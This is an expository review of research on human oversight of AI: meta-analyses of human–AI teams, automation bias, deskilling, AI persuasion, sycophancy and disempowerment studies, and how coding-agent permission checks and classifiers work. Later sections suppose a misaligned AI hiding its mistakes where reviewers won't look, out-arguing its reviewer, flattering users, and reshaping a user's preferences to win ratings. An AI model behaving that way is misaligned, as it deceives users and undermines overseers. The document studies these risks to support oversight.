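Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, explain why synergy and augmentation both matter. If only accuracy matters and there is no synergy, one might as well use the person or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate. But augmentation is a sensible test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI's values don't match people's. Anyone worried about misalignment therefore has a reason to care about augmentation even without synergy.

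Some experiments measure accuracy, others speed or the quality of writing. To combine them, researchers convert each result into a standard unit called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of two groups, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. J is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N participants. If 20 people with AI average 75 points, 20 people without it average 70, and s is 10, then g is 0.98 × 5/10 = 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These labels are a poor guide to practical importance, because the same five points would give a g twice as large if individual scores varied half as much.

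### The 2026 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size (g) of 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70 per cent of people working alone.

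Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI alone, so for more than nine in ten of the results we can't say whether the AI would have done better by itself. In those 171, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

Comparing the pair with the better of the two is slightly unfair to the pair, because researchers pick the better performer after seeing the scores, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If a person and an AI were equally good, and each score came from 30 independent trials, this would raise the score the pair has to beat by about 0.1. That isn't enough to explain the whole gap. But a hospital choosing between a doctor and a program may not know in advance which is better, so it can't always get the better performer's result.

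The results also vary widely. About 93 per cent of the variation in augmentation, and 94 per cent in synergy, cannot be explained by sampling error (a statistic called I²). The averages are therefore a poor guide to what a particular company or hospital should expect.

Some of this variation follows a pattern. AI helped people more when it was better than them at the task, and its lead was largest in tasks where people chose between set options. Augmentation and synergy were both higher when people and AI handled different parts of the work. People also gained more when the AI explained its output, and crowdworkers gained less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses, because the features overlap between experiments and they didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

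The benefit to people may be overstated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results, although a second test found no sign of missing studies. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrank the loss compared with the better performer from 0.35 to 0.20, but the loss was still statistically significant.

### A review by AI agents

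AI agents did nearly all the work for this meta-analysis. They started with 1,759 records and followed citations until they had 15,495. They kept 2,403 papers after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the full texts, then extracted the numbers. The process repeats on a schedule, so the estimates will change as new papers come out.

OpenAI models ran these stages, and an Anthropic model audited 30 papers at each one. The auditor agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full texts. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the disagreements to borderline abstracts and to full texts the auditor couldn't open. But most papers are rejected at each stage, so an auditor that rejected every paper without reading it would agree with about 84 per cent of the abstract decisions and 83 per cent of the full-text decisions in a typical sample. The auditor found no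 wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in its 30 papers, but that result is compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten.

The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check and not a formal test of reliability. They also included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review takes months, so many of the AI systems in the experiments were probably well behind those available in October 2026.

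### What the 2024 meta-analysis found

The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023 and mostly on older kinds of AI. The results were similar. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The confidence intervals in the two meta-analyses overlap, so we can't conclude that pairs have become worse. But the meta-analyses share almost no studies, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to one generation of AI.

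The 2024 paper also found that the pair beat both members working alone when the person was better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In more than 95 per cent of these systems, the person made the final decision, so the stronger member of the pair generally decided only when that member was the person. These results therefore can't separate the effect of a person's skill from the effect of her authority. A pair might also gain if a stronger AI made the final decision after receiving a person's suggestions, but few of the experiments tried this.

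### How good judgement can lower the score

A person can correct some of an AI's mistakes and still make the result worse. For example, in 100 yes-or-no decisions, the AI alone might be right in 90 cases and the person alone in 75. If she keeps 92 per cent of the AI's correct advice and overturns 30 per cent of its wrong advice, she corrects 3 of its 10 mistakes but spoils 7.2 of its 90 correct answers. Together they are right in 82.8 + 3 = 85.8 cases, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

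The table shows what happens if she treats advice from a weaker or a stronger AI in the same way.

| AI alone | Correct advice she keeps | Wrong advice she corrects | Pair | Change from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 69.0 | 7.5 | 76.5 | +1.5 |
| 90 | 82.8 | 3.0 | 85.8 | −4.2 |
| 99 | 91.1 | 0.3 | 91.4 | −7.6 |

A person paired with the weakest AI does better than either would alone. But the strongest AI makes so few mistakes that the person has almost nothing to correct and many opportunities to make its work worse.

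Suppose a fraction q of the advice is wrong, and she overturns a fraction c of the wrong advice and r of the right advice. She improves on the AI only if:

c / r > (1 − q) / q

This is the earlier formula for when approval is worth having, except that it ignores the time she spends and treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the example, c/r is 30/8, or 3.75. To improve on the AI, she needs c/r to be above 3 if the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, above 9 at 90 per cent, and above 99 at 99 per cent.

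Mistakes often aren't equally harmful, though. With the AI that is right in 90 cases, she introduces 7.2 mistakes and removes 3, so her review is still worthwhile if each mistake she removes would have done more than 2.4 times as much harm as each one she introduces. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper gives medical and bail decisions as examples where preventing rare but very harmful errors could justify including people.

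### Automation bias in radiologists

People may not overturn enough wrong advice because they tend to accept what a machine recommends. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment on this by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

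The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the moderately experienced, the figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent, and for the very experienced, 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly.

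The radiologists also wrongly rated about a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right. If these rates apply to the 40 test cases, the least experienced radiologists were right about 62 per cent of the time overall, but would have been right 70 per cent of the time if they had copied every suggestion. The most experienced were right about 71 per cent of the time, barely better than copying.

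The experiment probably overstates the problem in clinics, because real products make far fewer mistakes and the readings had no consequences for patients. The bias may not be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether the researchers said it came from an AI or a human expert.

An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. This was a small study with an unusually high number of errors, but it is worrying for oversight because reviewers who look only at what the AI flags can't find the problems it misses.

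Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI had access to a language model's suggestions on six cases. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the other. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

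### Less effort with a better AI

A better AI can also lead people to check less carefully. Dell'Acqua (2022) studied this in a field experiment with recruiters who used AI to assess job applicants. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of where AI now exceeds people, recruiters with a higher-quality AI read the CVs less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

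The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose the person starts with an AI that is right in 85 cases. She expects mistakes, so she checks carefully and overturns half of the wrong advice, and the pair scores 85.7. With an AI that is right in 90 cases, she checks less carefully and overturns only 30 per cent of the wrong advice. The pair scores 85.8, so nearly all of the AI's improvement is lost. If she overturned only 20 per cent, the pair would score 84.8, worse than with the weaker AI.

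Checking less is reasonable when there are fewer mistakes to find. But people who notice few mistakes can't easily tell whether the AI is making few or they have stopped checking.

### Wrong guesses about when to trust

Even a careful person has to decide in each case whether to trust their own judgement or the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. Participants saw a case, the AI's prediction and sometimes a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. The AI was 73 per cent accurate on each task, and the interface and participant pool were also the same.

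| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's mistakes had been independent of the AI's, the person, the AI or both would have been right on about 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews. The pairs got most of the way to that limit with the birds. With the reviews, they would have done better by always following the AI.

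Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong about it. That fits both results, though the experiment didn't test it directly. People can also trust AI too little. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and on average did no better with them than without.

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried to help people judge whether to trust themselves or the AI by estimating how likely each person was to be right. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers used a few of each person's answers to build rules that imitated how that person decided. Participants could correct these rules. A program then applied the rules to similar cases with known answers to estimate the person's accuracy, and compared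 it with the AI's. In an experiment with 293 people, designs based on this comparison led to more appropriate reliance on the AI than showing its confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. They also improved team performance.

Another option is to let people learn from results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice or feedback, which gives people little chance to learn which cases the AI gets wrong.

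Synergy was about −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, with synergy of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out which ones to believe. But none of the studies randomly varied feedback, and only 24 effect sizes involve both feedback and explanations. The result is a good reason to run an experiment that randomly varies feedback, and it suggests that the averages underestimate how well people and AI can do together with practice.

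Both remedies depend on knowing the correct answers, which may come late or never. Radiologists, for example, may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer.

### Dividing the work in medicine

If people are poor at deciding when to overrule a better machine, giving the person and the machine different jobs may help. Medical studies have tested both arrangements.

Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases, half with the language model GPT-4 and half with only their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors using GPT-4 gained almost nothing from access to answers much better than their own, although the trial was small enough to have missed a modest benefit.

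The Swedish MASAI trial used AI differently in breast-cancer screening. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI's score determined how much human attention each mammogram received, but radiologists still made the diagnosis.

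The trial randomised about 106,000 women. The main results, which Sánchez compiles from several papers, were:

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

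The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The cancers found between screenings are especially important, because they include cancers that the readers missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on them in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which covers the final stage of the trial. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure. The 12 per cent fall in these cancers was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that AI-supported reading was better.

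This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory study, because the patients were real and the trial followed what happened to them afterwards. But the AI both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two, so it doesn't show that the division of labour caused the benefit. It also had no group in which the AI read the mammograms alone, so it can't establish synergy.

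It also leaves some medical questions open. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumors that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. That is encouraging, but the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

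A cancer with a low risk score gets only one reader, who may be less alert because of the score. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, the other 13 per cent would have had only one reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent, so a better AI can make this division of labour safer even if radiologists get no better at overruling it.

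In another design, people and the AI first assess each case separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI couldn't bias the first two readings or clear a case that a radiologist had flagged. This design gives up the labour savings that made MASAI attractive.

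Sánchez offers a reason why AI helped more with images than with written cases. A radiologist can check a marked area quickly by looking at it, but checking a well-written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor can't easily tell when to accept it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests giving people outputs that are much easier to check than to produce.

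### Overseeing a stronger system

These results are awkward for anyone who relies on human review to keep AI safe. People improve an AI's decisions least when the AI is better than they are, which is also when they are most likely to want to use it. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of oversight directly. Working alone, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then questioned a language model for as long as they liked and could change their answers. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

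People were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent of the time after talking to the model, compared with 75 per cent for the model by itself. After talking to it, they got 72 of the 192 questions right that the model got wrong by itself, or 37.5 per cent. The overall score implies that they were right on about 82 per cent of the questions the model got right. They therefore overturned wrong advice at about twice the rate at which they overturned right advice. As in the worked example, they needed a ratio above three to do better than a model that is right three times in four.

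They did catch some errors by skilful questioning. In 40 of the 72 cases, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave a better answer during the conversation than it had before the experiment.

A reviewer who agreed with the model every time would have scored 75 per cent, beating the participants but catching no errors. So overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. That method might still be better where an uncaught error would be very harmful.

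This experiment used models from 2023 and participants with no special knowledge of law or medicine. Experts would probably have caught more errors, but today they would have to be better than a much stronger AI. Margondai and colleagues conclude that organisations should stop having people review a stronger system as a formality, and instead have them specify tasks, handle exceptions and check results where errors have serious consequences. This seems sensible, though someone still has to recognise which cases are exceptions.

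### Accurate work towards the wrong goal

All these experiments measure performance on a task the researchers chose. Except where the researchers planted errors, the AI's mistakes come mainly from a lack of ability or information. The experiments therefore test how well people correct an incompetent system, not how well they control a misaligned one.

A system with the wrong goal might make its mistakes where people are least likely to notice them. In the worked example, the person overturned 30 per cent of the wrong advice, and the pair scored 85.8. If the AI were equally accurate but made all 10 of its mistakes in cases where she never questions its advice, the pair would score 82.8. Both systems would still score 90 per cent when tested without her, even if the second system's mistakes all served a purpose she would object to.

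The answers used to score predictions can also measure the wrong thing. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected American patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost and used this as a measure of how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, it selected too few Black patients. In a simulation with data from 49,618 patients, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

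The algorithm was good at predicting costs, the task its developers had set, so a test of its accuracy at that task would not have revealed the problem. A doctor reviewing its recommendations one patient at a time would have had little chance of seeing it either. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing thousands of patients and asking what the algorithm should have been predicting.

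## Studies of how working with AI changes people

A typical experiment on human-AI teams lasts one session, so researchers can treat the person's skills and values as fixed, but both may change over months of use. This matters for oversight because a person can correct a machine only if her skill and judgement stay independent of it.

A programmer who works with a coding agent every day might lose the ability to spot a bug by reading code. She might come to believe that untested code is good enough because the agent keeps telling her so. Or she might keep her skill and her standards but stop using them, and accept whatever the agent proposes. Researchers need different evidence for each of these changes. They can detect a loss of skill by watching people work without AI, and a shift in opinion by asking people what they think before and after using it. Seeing whether people are handing over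 decisions requires records of what they ask AI to do.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for polyps, which are growths in the bowel. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

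*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The AI was on only on some days, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

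The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

But the study wasn't randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission and thinks differences between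 the earlier and later patients probably still affected the results. The fall was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which could partly be a return to normal after a few lucky months.

Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. Either they had become less careful while using it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. If a difference between the patients explains some of the fall, the doctors lost less skill than the results suggest.

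### A contrary result from Norway

Sánchez searched the medical literature for direct evidence of lost skill and found only the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since reported a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

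| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval makes a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a smaller fall is still possible. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice over more than a year, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

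Both studies, which share an author in Yuichi Mori, could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the AI, since it hadn't helped them. AI may even be useful in training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and concluded that learning with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

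The evidence for lost skill is therefore weak, but even a modest loss could matter for oversight. In the earlier example of a programmer who reviews an agent's changes, each review saved her 1.8 minutes on average when she caught half of the bad changes. If she caught 21 per cent fewer of them, the same proportion by which the Polish detection rate fell, each review would save her about 0.75 minutes.

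### Pupils who never learn the skill

Unlike the Polish doctors, who already had a skill they could lose, pupils who rely on AI might never acquire the skills they would need to work without it. Some of these pupils will later have to check AI's work.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned groups of Turkish high-school pupils, 839 in all, to practise maths with or without AI, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments. Some pupils had a fairly unrestricted version of GPT-4. Others had a version that gave hints rather than answers, as *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) explains.

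AI improved the pupils' performance during practice. But on a later exam without AI, those who had used the unrestricted version did worse than those who had never had AI. The hints version largely avoided this harm, though *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this doesn't mean it improved learning.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Polish study, because differences between the pupils are less likely to explain the result. But the study covered only one subject in one country, and it assigned pupils in groups, which gives less information than assigning the 839 pupils separately.

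Other experiments have had different results. In two trials in physics classes at a Chinese high school, AI feedback or help had small and statistically insignificant effects on scores in an exam taken without AI. Kestin and colleagues found that university physics students learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active classroom teaching. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also found a benefit. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), however, used records from a commercial maths platform and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. Four of its authors work for the company that owns the platform.

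The most plausible explanation for the mixed results is that AI harms learning when it does the part of the work pupils would have learned from. A coding agent usually does that part, because most of its users want finished code rather than a hint.

### AI against champion debaters

AI can also change a person's mind without reducing her skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared how persuasive AI and people were. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

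| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

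The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

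In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence relative to the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, and AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. One conversation therefore does little lasting harm or good, but people who work with an assistant talk to it every day, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

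These systems were instructed to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results don't show how much an ordinary assistant changes people's minds. But a misaligned agent arguing for its own proposal may be more persuasive to its reviewer than a champion debater would be. Limiting the length of the agent's argument might protect the reviewer, but it could also remove information she needs. Knowledge may help a little, since AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. If so, a reviewer who loses her expertise also becomes easier to persuade.

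### How approval rewards agreement

An assistant can influence people without any instruction to persuade them, by agreeing with what they already think. This tendency is called sycophancy, and a common training method can reward it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline the method:

1. The assistant writes several answers to a question, and people choose the one they prefer.
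2. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score.
3. Training changes the assistant so that its answers get higher scores.

Suppose many users hold the same mistaken belief, and each compares an answer that corrects it with one that agrees. If 40 per cent recognise that the correction is right and choose it, the other 60 per cent choose the agreeable answer, and the preference model scores it higher. The assistant then gets the most reward by agreeing every time, even though users preferred agreement only slightly and none asked for flattery. Its agreement may strengthen the mistaken belief, so that even fewer users choose the correction in the next round.

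People sometimes prefer sycophantic answers, as participants did in one of the earlier experiments. But companies now also train assistants on written principles, and users may value accuracy more than agreement. How much sycophancy remains therefore depends on the product.

### Handing decisions to a chatbot

Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own or her actions less consistent with her values. A transcript rarely reveals what somebody values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

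A small Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in each of these respects. It was told to choose "severe" if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a delusion, or the user left many decisions in different parts of her life to the chatbot. The researchers then grouped similar conversations and had a model summarise them, so that nobody needed to read users' private messages.

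Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations. A moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

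These figures are rough. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. But there were only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would also be within one level unless the human had chosen "severe". The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't track whether a person gradually handed over more of her life to the AI.

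The low rate for software isn't very reassuring either, because the rating scheme treats handing over technical tasks as harmless. A programmer who accepted every change without reading it would probably not have counted. That is reasonable for a study of personal values, but it can't show whether programmers still exercise judgement over their agents.

Sharma and colleagues also think disempowerment could matter well before fully autonomous agents replace people. They expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI. Those teams could win because they are more efficient, even if their work no longer reflects the values of the people in them. Important work could then drift away from human values while people are still involved in all of it.

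### What the thumbs-up missed

The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and the pattern was similar across subjects.

The ratings were different when there were signs of actual harm. Users gave below-average ratings to conversations in which they had acted against their values, and they often said they regretted it. But they gave above-average ratings when they had apparently come to believe something false. This is what we would expect if people appreciate these conversations unless they notice the harm.

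We can't conclude that users preferred to be disempowered. They rated whole conversations without seeing alternative answers, and people who rate conversations may not be typical.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering its user, generated 32 answers to each and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Picking the highest-scoring answers barely changed how often they were disempowering. By comparison, if one answer in five were disempowering and the model always scored those highest, picking the best of eight would produce a disempowering answer 83 per cent of the time. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset users' taste for disempowering answers but didn't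 lead the model to discourage them.

### An assistant that changes what its user wants

If an assistant shapes the preferences it is supposed to serve, the user's satisfaction is weak evidence that it is well aligned. Suppose a programmer scores code by its readability and how quickly the assistant delivers it. In January she gives readability a weight of 0.7 and speed 0.3. Clean code scores 8 for readability and 5 for speed, and messy code scores 3 and 9. After months of receiving messy code, she gets used to it, and by June her weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

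| Her satisfaction | Clean code | Messy code |
|---|---|---|
| With her January weights | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| With her June weights | 5.6 | 7.8 |

An agent that learned her values in January and respected them would earn a 7.1. One that got her used to messy code would eventually earn a 7.8, although its work would rate only 4.8 by her original standards. Judged by her ratings, the second agent would seem better aligned. If it also learned from those ratings, it would infer that she had always wanted messy code.

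Being in the loop doesn't protect a programmer whose standards shift while she works with an AI, because she sincerely approves every change to the code. Someone who compared the code with what she had asked for in January might notice the difference, but wouldn't know whether she had been worn down or had learned something. She may, for example, have realised that nobody would read most of that code again.

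### Teachers change people too

Teachers, colleagues and friends also change what people believe and want, and most people are glad of it. An AI assistant sometimes has to change people's minds to help them when they are wrong. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, and notes that machines may shape human values as well as act on them.

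This is a good reply to anyone who treats all influence as harmful, and Sharma and colleagues accept much of it. They don't count a change in behaviour, a lost skill or deference to somebody else as disempowering in itself. People who use GPS may no longer be able to navigate by the stars, but they don't need that skill to act on their values. An overseer, however, does need the skill of checking the machine.

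A teacher is under less pressure to please than an AI assistant, because she can give a bad mark without losing her job. The pressure would be much the same if her pay depended on pupils' ratings after every lesson. She also reaches only a few dozen pupils at a time, while the company behind a popular assistant can influence millions of people in the same direction. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

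Sharma and colleagues' definition includes tests for telling good influence from bad. The easiest to apply is whether a person's beliefs became more accurate, because someone else can check the facts. Determining whether a value judgement is authentically hers is much harder. They describe values as deep principles that each person has to discover for herself, but people have always discovered their values partly through other people, and they don't specify how much help is too much.

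Regret is easier to observe, and it identified some of the messages that users wished they hadn't sent. But most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret, and somebody whose values have changed will judge the change by her new values. Asking her in advance which changes she would accept would instead rule out a lot of good teaching that she couldn't have foreseen.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest comparing AI's influence with that of whatever it replaces, because much political advocacy is already misleading. Researchers could study everyday assistants in a similar way by randomly assigning some people to work without one for several months. They could then ask everyone about their values and have them make decisions without AI. Differences between the groups would show how much the assistant had changed its users, though whether the change was for the better would still be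 debatable.

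## Usage data on how people supervise coding agents

A coding agent can log each permission request and reply, so its makers can see how people supervise it in ordinary work. Much of the published data comes from Anthropic's measurements of its own product. Other researchers have contributed surveys, code review records and an experiment with a simulated assistant.

### How an agent asks

In manual mode, Claude Code pauses before running a command and shows it to the programmer. She can allow it, refuse it or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. If she refuses, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task.

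An approval request often shows the user the command but not what it will do to her files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information she needs. For example, deleting a folder may be harmless or disastrous depending on whether another program uses it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information (a few reports belong in both groups).

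In auto mode, other checks replace the programmer's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, they work as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the programmer can review them later in the project's version history.
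3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. It makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to step in.

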